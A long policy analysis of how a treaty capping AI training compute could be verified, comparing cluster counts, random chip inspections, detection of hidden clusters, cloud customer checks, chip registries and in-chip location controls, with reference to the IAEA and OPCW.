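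MIRI's researchers replied that the disagreement arose mostly because the reader had calculated the time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the treaty bans training runs above 10^24. They also pointed out that the calculation assumed 16-bit arithmetic, whereas developers can now train at 8-bit precision, which is twice as fast.

Both replies are correct. At 8-bit precision, the reader's own method gives 32 H100s instead of 64. A cluster of 64 would reach 10^24 FLOP in 183 days, only slightly longer than some commercial training runs, so a treaty that bans runs above that level could not safely leave such clusters unmonitored.

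But this only shifts the argument to whether the ban belongs at 10^24 FLOP, where the evidence is much weaker. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. It chose a level below today's frontier as a precaution, comparing the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. Larger runs have so far been survivable, which is a fair reason to doubt that 10^24 FLOP is dangerous with present methods. It is weaker evidence of what the same compute could achieve after methods have improved for several years.

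A limit of 64 would make enforcement easier. It would exempt anyone with up to eight H100 servers or three B200 servers, which probably includes most university laboratories. It would also exempt much of the group that the timetable leaves until year 2.

Another reader argued that enforceability should be a central consideration. If superintelligence took only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in just over a day, inspectors could not prevent it, so the reader thought a treaty should concentrate on levels that they can police. MIRI accepts that higher thresholds are more practical, since 100,000 chips are much easier to notice than 1,000, but it gave this little weight. It also admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

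That admission damages the case for a treaty between states that don't trust each other, because the cluster limit is meant to assure each side that the other has no hidden capacity to break the ban. If inspectors cannot reliably find clusters of 16 to 100 H100e, the margin depends on the smallest cluster they can find, and at 100 H100e it would be 117 days instead of two years. This gap in detection matters less if violations at this scale are isolated, because a few hidden laboratories training at 10^24 FLOP would still be far behind the models that everyone already has.

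### Pressure to go lower

The limits would have to fall over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, holding capability constant would mean lowering a cap of 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years, and the cluster limit from 16 H100s to about two. After three years the cluster limit would be the equivalent of about 0.6 H100s, or two to six home computers, and after five years a single home computer could exceed it.

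The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research into more efficient training methods, which would bind people whom a compute cap alone would not. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Authorities would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblowers, whether or not they own any chips.

If some research evaded the restrictions, the inspectorate's director could immediately lower the training thresholds or the cluster limit for up to 30 days. Keeping the change for longer would require the United States and China to agree. Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100e as a possible lower limit for clusters. At that limit, anyone with two ordinary H100 servers in one building would have to declare them.

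## How monitoring work grows as the cap falls

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, inspectors enforcing a cap have to make sure that declared chips aren't used in forbidden runs, that new chips go only to declared sites, and that nobody is hiding a cluster. How much work this takes depends on how many clusters are big enough to break the cap, how many chips an inspector has to check to find one violation, and how easy clusters of that size are to spot from outside.

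### How many clusters a lower line adds

Scher and colleagues assumed that the sizes of the world's AI clusters follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to Epoch AI's cluster dataset. Pareto distributions describe quantities, such as personal wealth, that have a few very large values and many small ones. The number of clusters above size x is proportional to x^-a, so lowering the threshold x tenfold multiplies the number of clusters above it by 10^a.

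As the cap falls, the number of clusters to monitor grows faster than their total computing power. There are 10^a times as many clusters between 13,000 and 130,000 H100e as between 130,000 and 1.3 million, but they are a tenth of the size on average, so together they have 10^(a-1) times as much computing power. If a is 0.6, the lower band has four times as many clusters as the upper band and 40% as much computing power. If a is 0.9, it has eight times as many clusters and 79% as much computing power.

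Older counts of data centres suggest values of a roughly between those two. *Compute at Scale* (2023), an industry survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, estimates that the world had about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts, another 400 between 10 and 100 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Lowering the threshold from 100 megawatts to 10 multiplies the count by 3.9, which gives an exponent of about 0.6. Lowering it from 10 to 0.1 multiplies the count by between 19 and 56, which gives 0.6 to 0.9. These counts include every kind of data centre, so they are only a guide to the shape of the curve for AI clusters.

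The table starts from the 25 known sites above 130,000 H100e and extends the curve to smaller sizes. The last two columns give the computing power of the clusters that each row adds to those in the row above.

**Clusters above each line, projected from 25 known sites**

| Line | Smallest cluster (H100e) | Clusters, a = 0.6 | Clusters, a = 0.9 | H100e added, a = 0.6 | H100e added, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
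| 10^27 FLOP | 130,000 | 25 | 25 | – | – |
| 10^26 FLOP | 13,000 | 100 | 200 | 2.9 million | 6.0 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 | 400 | 1,600 | 1.2 million | 4.8 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 130 | 1,600 | 12,500 | 0.5 million | 3.8 million |
| Draft treaty's cluster limit | 16 | 5,500 | 83,000 | 0.2 million | 2.8 million |

Lowering the cap from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP multiplies the number of clusters by about 60 if the exponent a is 0.6, and by 500 if it is 0.9. At 0.6, the added clusters have 4.6 million H100e in total, about half as much as the 25 large sites, so inspectors would do far more work to cover a modest amount of extra hardware. At 0.9, the added clusters have 14.6 million H100e, 50% more than the large sites, so they would be worth monitoring for their computing power alone.

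The difference also affects how well the draft treaty's plan to register the largest clusters first would work. Scher and colleagues expect this order to bring most of the world's chips under supervision quickly, even though reaching most of the clusters would take much longer. Their expectation is safe if a is 0.6, but less so if a is 0.9.

### How far to trust the curve

The data behind the Pareto fit contain little information about small clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes a machine only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when it started operating. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed about 2,000 chips to qualify. Older machines in the dataset can be smaller, because the leading machines were smaller then. Extending the curve to 130 or 16 chips still means assuming that the pattern continues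 well below the size of recent entries.

Pilz and colleagues also note that cloud companies may publicise their largest machines and have no reason to mention the rest. The dataset covers 20% to 37% of the H100s that Nvidia had made by the end of 2024, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. If small clusters are missing most often, the fitted exponent is too low. But Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in machines large enough to meet their definition. If they are right, small clusters have little of the world's computing power, which would favour an exponent well below 1.

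The newer list of individual data centres thins out in the same way. From 25 sites above 130,000 H100e, the curve predicts 38 sites above 65,000 if a is 0.6 and 47 if a is 0.9, but only 34 are known. Epoch AI's coverage weakens at about this size, so the shortfall probably reflects sites missing from the list more than a real scarcity.

The total stock of chips provides another check. The 25 sites have about 9.7 million H100e, and adding every other cluster with at least 16 H100e brings the total to about 14 million if a = 0.6 or 27 million if a = 0.9. At recent growth rates, the industry will have sold about 50 million by the end of 2026, of which at least 30 million should be running. Scaling the curves up to match those 30 million would at least double the counts in the a = 0.6 column but add only about a tenth to those in the a = 0.9 column.

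The stock of chips also limits how steep the curve can be. For the 25 large sites alone, the standard formula gives a Pareto exponent of about 1.25. If that slope continued down to 130 H100e, the clusters below 130,000 H100e would hold a total of about 75 million H100e. That is more than the industry has ever sold, so the curve must flatten somewhere in that range.

Growth in the number of campuses covered may slow a great deal as the threshold falls. *AI for AI* (2026), a study of how to power new AI data centres, found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fitted the capacities of existing and planned campuses in Texas well after one huge project was left out. With the fitted mean of 225 megawatts and standard deviation of 1,540, about 28% of campuses exceed 100 megawatts, 73% exceed 10 and 96% exceed 1. Lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts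 to 1 would then add only a third more campuses, whereas under a Pareto curve with a = 0.9 it would add nearly seven times the number already above 10 megawatts.

The Texas figures describe campuses, which are large, so they leave out the server rooms of universities and hospitals. They are still a good reason to treat the bottom two rows of the table as rough. There is fairly good evidence for an increase of four to eight times as the cap falls from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, but nobody has good evidence on whether the world has 2,000 or 15,000 clusters above 130 H100e.

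### Random checks on declared chips

Inspectors don't have to check every declared chip, because a forbidden run leaves evidence on all the chips that took part, and finding one is enough. Suppose the world has N chips and a forbidden run used k of them. A randomly chosen chip has a probability of 1 - k/N of being innocent. The probability that n random checks all miss the run is

(1 - k/N)^n ≈ e^(-nk/N)

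For a 95% chance of finding the run, this has to equal 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3, so nk/N = 3 and

n ≈ 3N/k

The number of checks is inversely proportional to the size of the run, so a cap ten times lower needs ten times as many.

**Random checks needed to find one run with 95% probability**

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips in a 90-day run | Checks, stock of 20 million | Checks, stock of 50 million | Share of all chips |
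|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 460 | 1,150 | 0.002% |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 4,600 | 11,500 | 0.02% |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 46,000 | 115,000 | 0.2% |
| 10^24 | 130 | 460,000 | 1.15 million | 2.3% |

Inspectors would have to repeat these checks every 90 days. At a cap of 10^23 FLOP, where a run needs only 13 chips, they would have to check about a fifth of the world's chips each time.

The calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips, since they cannot sample a hidden chip, and that owners cannot predict which chips inspectors will choose. It also assumes that every chip keeps a record of its activity, that the owner cannot alter this record, and that inspectors always read it correctly. Today's chips do not keep such records.

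Some other assumptions matter less. A less efficient developer would use more chips, which would make the run easier to find. A developer willing to train for a year could use a quarter as many chips. This would quadruple the number of checks needed, but inspectors would also have four times as long to do them. Differences in chip speed matter little as long as inspectors check faster chips proportionately more often.

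A lower cap also adds work at sites that inspectors already monitor. Amazon's New Carlisle campus has 818,000 H100e. Inspectors would need about 19 random checks every 90 days to find a run of 10^27 FLOP there, and about 19,000 to find a run of 10^24 FLOP on 130 of the same chips. They could not avoid this work by treating large, well-known companies as low-risk, because a small forbidden run is hardest to find among many lawful ones.

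### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how chips could keep the records that random checks rely on. Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory. It also stores a hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the copy but that practically no other data would produce.
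2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the matching copy. Inspectors test whether the transcript is genuine and whether the run it describes was within the limit.

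A developer that cannot explain a hash has in effect failed the inspection. Inspectors wouldn't have to see the model or the data directly, because parts of the comparison could use methods that keep both secret, though several of these methods are open research problems in Shavit's scheme.

Shavit's formula for the number of checks is a more general version of 3N/k. In the notation used above, with p as the desired probability of finding the run, m as the days between rounds of inspection, T as the length of the run in days and f as the average number of copies each chip saves per day, it is

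n = [ln(1 - p) / ln(1 - (k/N)(1 - e^(-fm)))] × m/T

The term 1 - e^(-fm) is the probability that a chip has saved at least one copy since the last round. Shavit assumes monthly rounds and an average of one copy every ten days, which makes this probability 95%. If the probability were 100% and each round lasted as long as the run, the formula would reduce to 3N/k for p = 0.95.

Shavit calculates that, to have a 90% chance of finding a training run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP among 10 million H100s, inspectors would need to check 58 chips a year. They would need to check about 6,000 for a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and 77,000 for one of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. For a run the size of GPT-3's (3.1 × 10^23 FLOP), they would need to check 2.4 million, or about one chip in four.

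The two methods give similar results. For 20 million H100e and a cap of 10^25 FLOP, Shavit's formula gives about 150,000 checks a year. The simpler formula gives 190,000. The figure is higher mainly because the simpler formula uses 95% certainty instead of 90%.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. For 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks a year each, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021. Shavit guessed the figure of 1,000, assuming that owners might bring their chips to a central location.

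At the same rate, monitoring a stock of 20 million H100e would take two inspectors under a cap at 10^27 FLOP, 19 at 10^26, about 190 at 10^25 and 1,900 at 10^24. With today's larger stock, a cap at 10^24 would take closer to 4,700 inspectors, 17 times as many as the IAEA has. A cap at 10^27 would take only about five people to check chips, even if negotiating access and analysing the results took many more.

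These figures are somewhat too low for a strict cap. A copy that a chip saved early in a run doesn't show that the run exceeded the cap, because the developer might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises to detect only runs of at least twice the cap. Inspectors could detect smaller violations by checking for runs of half the size, but this would double the number of checks.

A harder problem is that some chips cannot be monitored. Older ones lack the necessary security features, and owners use others for work such as climate modelling, which inspectors cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips. Exempting 1% of 20 million chips would hardly matter under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, because those 200,000 chips are barely more than one run needs. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they could support about 1,500 runs at once.

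Inspectors could instead monitor every declared chip continuously with cameras, power meters and network traffic monitors. *How to Catch a GPU* considers this approach less sensitive to the cap, because the amount of equipment depends on the number of chips. It would still cost more at a low cap, since more owners would need the equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that checks built into the chips would not depend on auditors' capacity. Expert opinion on building them ranges from it taking two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

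### Signs of a hidden cluster

Random checks cannot find undeclared chips. To find those, a state has to look for outward signs, and most of these become weaker as clusters get smaller. The table shows how useful Scher and colleagues think each kind of evidence would be for international inspectors.

**Usefulness of evidence for finding clusters of different sizes (H100e)**

| Evidence | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
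|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | None | None |
| Power use | High | High | None | None | None |
| Sales records | High | High | High | High | High |
| On-site inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

The ratings are judgements, and those for small clusters look generous. A sales record shows who bought the chips, who may no longer have them. In a separate table for governments searching their own territory, Scher and colleagues rate sales records as only somewhat useful for 100 chips or fewer. A whistleblower is also less likely, because a small cluster has few staff. Inspectors can confirm a suspicion about a cluster of almost any size, but they first need a reason to visit the building.

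#### 100,000 chips

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. Supplying that much power requires large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. The cooling equipment is also easy to see, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes it as a key feature for finding large data centres.

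A determined government might still hide a site of this size. Scher and Thiergart mention that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could in principle power a large cluster without the public grid. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding such a site would be difficult but can't be ruled out entirely.

#### 10,000 chips

A cluster of about 10 megawatts is close to the smallest that can be reliably detected from above. Its computers would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to about nine times that size have a cooling tower, so such a small building with that much cooling equipment would look unusual.

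*How to Catch a GPU* cites Joshua Clymer's test of a program that classifies buildings from satellite images. The program recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its limit of 10,000 chips rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may well do better.

Power use is weaker evidence at this size than the table suggests. Electricity companies can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and large hospitals can also have one. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw far more power.

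The largest cluster likely to escape notice from above has about 10,000 chips. It would need 117 days for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in American state law, but only 12 days for 10^25 FLOP and little more than one day for 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore quickly break a cap set below 10^26 FLOP.

#### 1,000 chips and fewer

A cluster of 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt and can use ordinary air-cooled chillers of the kind common on hotels, supermarkets and offices. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings, and millions of businesses each use as much electricity. A cluster of 16 cannot be recognised from the outside.

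At these sizes, the search depends on paperwork and people. Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI computing power to named owners. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for seven hidden clusters capable of a 10^27 FLOP training run, if anyone could hide clusters that large, or more than 7,000 capable of a 10^24 FLOP run.

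*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds some less obvious sources of evidence, such as the records of companies that supply the many specialised components data centres need besides chips. These records may reveal a site that chip sales do not. Inspectors could also borrow an IAEA practice and compare a declared building with its plans to confirm that it has no hidden rooms. This would help them find a small cluster inside a known data centre, but not one in an office basement.

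### False alarms and disputes

As the number of lawful buildings that resemble a hidden cluster grows, inspectors will visit the wrong one more often. Suppose there are ten hidden clusters, and investigators screen electricity records with a method that finds all of them but also flags 1% of lawful premises. If 1,000 lawful premises have a steady load of 10 megawatts, investigators get 20 alarms, half of them genuine. If a million lawful premises have a steady load of 100 kilowatts, they get about 10,000 alarms, of which about one in a thousand is genuine, so the method is useless by itself even though it is just as accurate.

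Chip checks also produce false alarms. A record might be missing because a chip failed, a technician replaced a part or the software had a fault. If this happened to one lawful chip in 10,000, the 460 checks needed every 90 days for a cap at 10^27 FLOP would produce a false alarm about once in five years. The 460,000 checks needed for a cap at 10^24 FLOP would produce one every two days.

An owner can probably explain most such cases, but each explanation takes time and may reveal something sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location or capacity, can reveal strategically important information. A state might therefore refuse an inspection to protect a lawful military site, and its rivals would have trouble distinguishing this from an attempt to hide a violation.

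Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to places with unusually high power use, including every aluminium smelter, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. This is feasible for smelters because there are few of them. At 100 kilowatts, the same approach would mean visiting supermarkets and telephone exchanges.

Frequent false alarms could also make real violations easier to excuse. Governments will take an alarm seriously if inspectors raise one in five years, but if inspectors raise 180 a year and nearly all turn out to be faults, a state that has broken the cap can plausibly claim another fault. A lower cap would therefore need more checks and more accurate ones. Inspectors would have to reduce the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million to keep false alarms as rare at a cap of 10^24 FLOP as at 10^27.

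### What nuclear and chemical inspectors manage

The IAEA's safeguards system checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its agreements covered 191 states by the end of June 2025. In 2024, the IAEA made more than 3,000 inspections and other visits at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The figures for 2023 were similar, and inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days a year per location.

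At the same intensity, inspecting the 100 to 200 clusters projected under a cap of 10^26 FLOP would take less than a sixth of the IAEA's field effort. A cap of 10^25 FLOP, with 400 to 1,600 clusters, would take between a third of that effort and slightly more than all of it. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would take up to ten times the IAEA's effort, and the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100e would take four to 64 times the IAEA's effort.

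The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a much larger industry by dividing it into tiers. States send annual declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists what these must contain. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and close precursors with few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with progressively more ordinary uses. The lowest tier covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, usually more than 200 tonnes a year. These plants are the most numerous and receive most of the inspections, but any one plant is rarely inspected.

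The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. At 200 inspections a year, inspectors would need eight years to visit each of 1,600 AI clusters once, and more than 60 years to visit 12,500.

Tiered inspections, with less time spent at smaller clusters, could make a low cap much less work to monitor. Under the projection for a = 0.9, inspectors might spend 11 days a year at each of the 200 clusters above 13,000 H100e, make one five-day visit a year to each of the 1,400 clusters between 1,300 and 13,000, and make one five-day visit a decade to each of the roughly 11,000 between 130 and 1,300. That would total about 14,500 days a year, close to the IAEA's present effort.

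But rare visits probably deter cheating less in AI than in chemistry. To make weapons, a chemical factory may have to change its equipment and raw materials, which leaves traces that an inspector can find later. A change of software can switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model, and back again before an inspector arrives. In the ten years between visits, a cluster of 130 H100e could finish about 40 runs of 10^24 FLOP. The tiers would work only if chips kept reliable records for the whole period, which requires the kind of hardware Shavit describes.

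Nuclear safeguards have a similar advantage. Inspectors can weigh, count and seal uranium, and if a state diverts some, its stock falls short of its records. A chip used in a forbidden training run is still in its rack afterwards, so counting chips would not reveal the run. The finished model is a file that anyone can copy, so catching a violation late does not undo it.

The nuclear industry also changes slowly. The IAEA reported more than 1,300 locations in both 2023 and 2024, whereas the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If that growth continued for three years, a fixed cap would need about 18 times as many random checks, even if nobody built a new site.

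Arms-control negotiators have sometimes left out of a treaty what they could not verify. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect. The same approach to AI would put the cap near 10^26 FLOP, at least until inspectors had a reliable way to find clusters smaller than 10,000 chips.

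## Whether chip makers and cloud companies can stand in for many targets

A low cap binds thousands of developers, but inspectors might not have to deal with each of them. Five companies design most of the world's AI chips, and five own 71% of them, according to Epoch AI. Google and Amazon are on both lists, so there are eight companies in total. If governments made those eight responsible for how their chips are used, a cap at 10^24 FLOP might need little more supervision than one at 10^27. Governments police money laundering in a similar way, by requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

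Relying on chip makers and cloud companies would change who does the checking, but every developer would still have to obey the cap. It would work only for chips that stay with a supervised company or have built-in usage reporting. Governments could use customer checks by cloud companies, a registry of chips, shared sites for small clusters, and controls inside the chips.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

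Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying banks' know-your-customer rules to cloud computing. American cloud companies would identify any customer approaching a compute threshold, find out who ultimately owns it, keep records and report high-risk cases to the Commerce Department. The department could then order them to cut the customer off. A cloud company can switch off rented chips at any time, but a government cannot recall exported ones.

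To enforce a cap, a cloud company needs to know only whether a customer is training a model and how much compute the training uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company could find this out without reading the customer's code or data.

1. The company counts the customer's chip-hours, which it already records for billing, and multiplies them by the chips' speed. The result is an upper limit on the size of any run.
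2. It looks at how the chips behave. Large training runs keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to or from the internet.
3. It compares this pattern with what the customer has declared and investigates any mismatch.

Software trained on data from one research cluster could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers vary more than the test data, and some would try to disguise their work. Even a 5% error rate could be too high. A cloud company with 50 customers above the compute threshold would have to look into two or three mistakes, but one with 20,000 would have to look into 1,000.

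A lower cap puts more customers above the threshold. An efficient run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million H100-hours, which cost at least $56 million to rent. Egan and Heim note that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, and they expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it. An efficient run of 10^23 FLOP takes only 28,000 H100-hours. A company that serves a chatbot from 13 H100s for three months uses as many without training anything, so a cloud company can no longer tell from the bill which customers need a closer look. Egan and Heim oppose a threshold low enough to cover all AI models because it would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

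Even at a high cap, the companies would have to choose the right number of chips to screen for. Heim and colleagues estimate that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. The European Commission's formula gives about 38,000 at that utilisation and 16-bit precision, and an efficient developer needs only 13,000. A cloud company that screened only customers with at least 60,000 chips could miss a violation by a customer with a quarter as many.

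Developers could also divide a run between cloud companies, as money launderers divide deposits to stay below a bank's reporting limit. A developer might train for a week with one company, save the model and continue with another. Heim and colleagues suggest watching how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, since someone using 13,000 chips for a week is conspicuous even if the week's total is legal, unlike someone using 13 chips. Cloud companies could compare customer lists, but competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim point to a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

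Customer checks work least well for companies that train models on their own chips. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI owned about 39% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and all three develop large models. Google's cloud division would in effect be checking Google. Heim and colleagues also worry about cloud companies with close financial ties to a developer, such as Amazon's to Anthropic, because both sides gain from faster progress. They propose outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly operating licences that a dishonest company could lose. This would again require inspectors inside the largest data centres, though there are few of them.

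#### American rules for cloud customers

In his now-revoked executive order, President Biden also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The department proposed rules for this in January 2024.

The newest American rule uses export controls to reach cloud customers. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally use chips abroad that it could not import, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters and anyone who later transfers the chips need a licence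 if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Indosat's racks in Indonesia are equivalent to about 5,800 H100s, far above the limit if the Shanghai start-up INF Tech still uses them all. Data centres that were already over the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

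The rule would be a poor way to enforce a low cap, because it applies to customers based on where they are headquartered, regardless of what they are training. A Chinese company renting 700 H100s would be below the limit and could reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. It could apparently rent 700 more at another data centre, as long as the two were not linked.

The Cloud Security Act, a milder proposal introduced in Congress in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

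### A registry of chips

A registry of AI chips would record who owns each one and where it is. Chip makers would report every sale, and owners every later transfer. Heim and colleagues suggest using a registry to check on cloud companies, since a regulator could compare the chips a company has bought with the clusters it has declared. No government appears to run such a registry yet.

The first sales of chips are easy to supervise, because nearly all the reports would come from a few designers and the companies that build servers around their chips. Resales are harder to supervise, because anyone who owns a server could resell it. With a cap at 10^26 FLOP, a registry could perhaps ignore sales of fewer than 1,000 chips, because an evader would need 13 such sales to get enough chips for one efficient run. With a cap at 10^23 FLOP, it would have to track individual servers, including those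 a bankrupt start-up sells at auction.

A registry has to include old chips, although registering only new ones would be simpler. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 38% of it in a year and 6% in three. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. Until they wear out, the roughly 50 million H100e sold so far could support about 385 runs of 10^27 FLOP at once, or 385,000 of 10^24.

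Chip makers' sales records would identify the first buyers of most chips. A cloud company that bought 100,000 chips can show an inspector where they are, but a reseller that bought 300 and sold them on may have kept poor records or closed down, and a smuggler will have falsified their records.

### Moving small clusters to shared sites

Under the draft treaty, owners of small covered clusters could keep their chips but might have to house them in a shared data centre and use them remotely.

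Moving small clusters into shared sites could cut the number of places to inspect to about a hundredth. Projections of cluster sizes imply that the world has between 5,100 and 81,000 clusters of 16 to 1,300 H100e, with a combined 0.7 to 6.6 million H100e. These would all fit in 70 to 660 shared sites of 10,000 H100e each, and each site would be large enough to justify permanent staff.

Moving clusters into shared sites would not reduce the number of owners, though. A shared site with 80 tenants is much like a small cloud company, so someone would have to check what each tenant was running. Authorities would also have to find the clusters before they could move them, and small clusters are the hardest to detect. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

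Many of the burdens would fall on researchers. A hospital that bought a server to keep patient records in the building would have to send the data elsewhere or give up the work. A robotics laboratory might need its chips next to its robots. The nearest shared site for universities in small countries could be abroad, under another government's laws.

Concentrating the chips also creates a risk if a state leaves the treaty. A state that seized a shared site would have 10,000 H100e in one building, and once it had networked them, it could break the ban in little more than a day. Scattered clusters of 100 H100e are awkward to combine. A departing state would have to give up or disable its clusters, but one that wanted to break the ban might refuse.

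Shared sites of this kind have only been proposed. Governments could test the idea cheaply by offering university laboratories free space and electricity in a national computing centre. Some laboratories would probably accept without a treaty.

### Location and usage controls inside the chips

Controls built into chips come closest to letting governments enforce a cap through a few companies. If these controls could verify every chip's location and block forbidden training runs, governments could concentrate on the five main designers and the factories that make their chips.

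Locating a chip is the easier problem. A server at a known place can send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That is precise enough to tell California from Shanghai, but not to identify a building.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of verifying where exported AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the chips among the options. In mid-November, legislators were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill.

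Accounts differ on whether chip tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do it. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

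The bill might also produce much weaker checks than its name suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and accepts "periodic on-site audits" as one way to meet it. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move the chips back beforehand. The wording seems to allow scheduled audits, though the department could insist on surprise visits.

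For a training cap, the bill's main weakness is that it covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. About 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, where the requirement would not apply. A chip's location also doesn't show how it is being used, so a chip in its approved data centre could be taking part in a forbidden training run.

Controls on how chips are used require extra features in the chip. It could keep tamper-proof records of the kind Shavit proposed, or send a signed statement of what it is running (remote attestation). Scher and colleagues consider remote attestation immature and think owners could defeat it by not installing the update it requires. Their treaty would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, and switch to built-in controls when these become reliable.

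Even if the controls worked, someone would have to trace the chips that stopped reporting. If one chip in 1,000 did so because of a fault, a lost connection or tampering, that would be 50,000 in a stock of 50 million H100e. These would be too few for an efficient 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP, but they could support about 385 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

### How well the substitution works at each level

The table is based on the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. The third column shows how many efficient 90-day runs the chips outside the five largest owners could support at once. The last column shows the share of the world's chips needed for ten such runs, an arbitrary limit on how much unsupervised hardware would be acceptable under a treaty.

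**Hardware outside the five largest owners, and how much a cap could leave unsupervised**

| Cap (FLOP) | H100e per run | Runs possible outside the five | Tolerable unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 45 | 6.5% |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 450 | 0.65% |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 4,500 | 0.065% |
| 10^24 | 130 | 45,000 | 0.0065% |
| 10^23 | 13 | 450,000 | 0.00065% |

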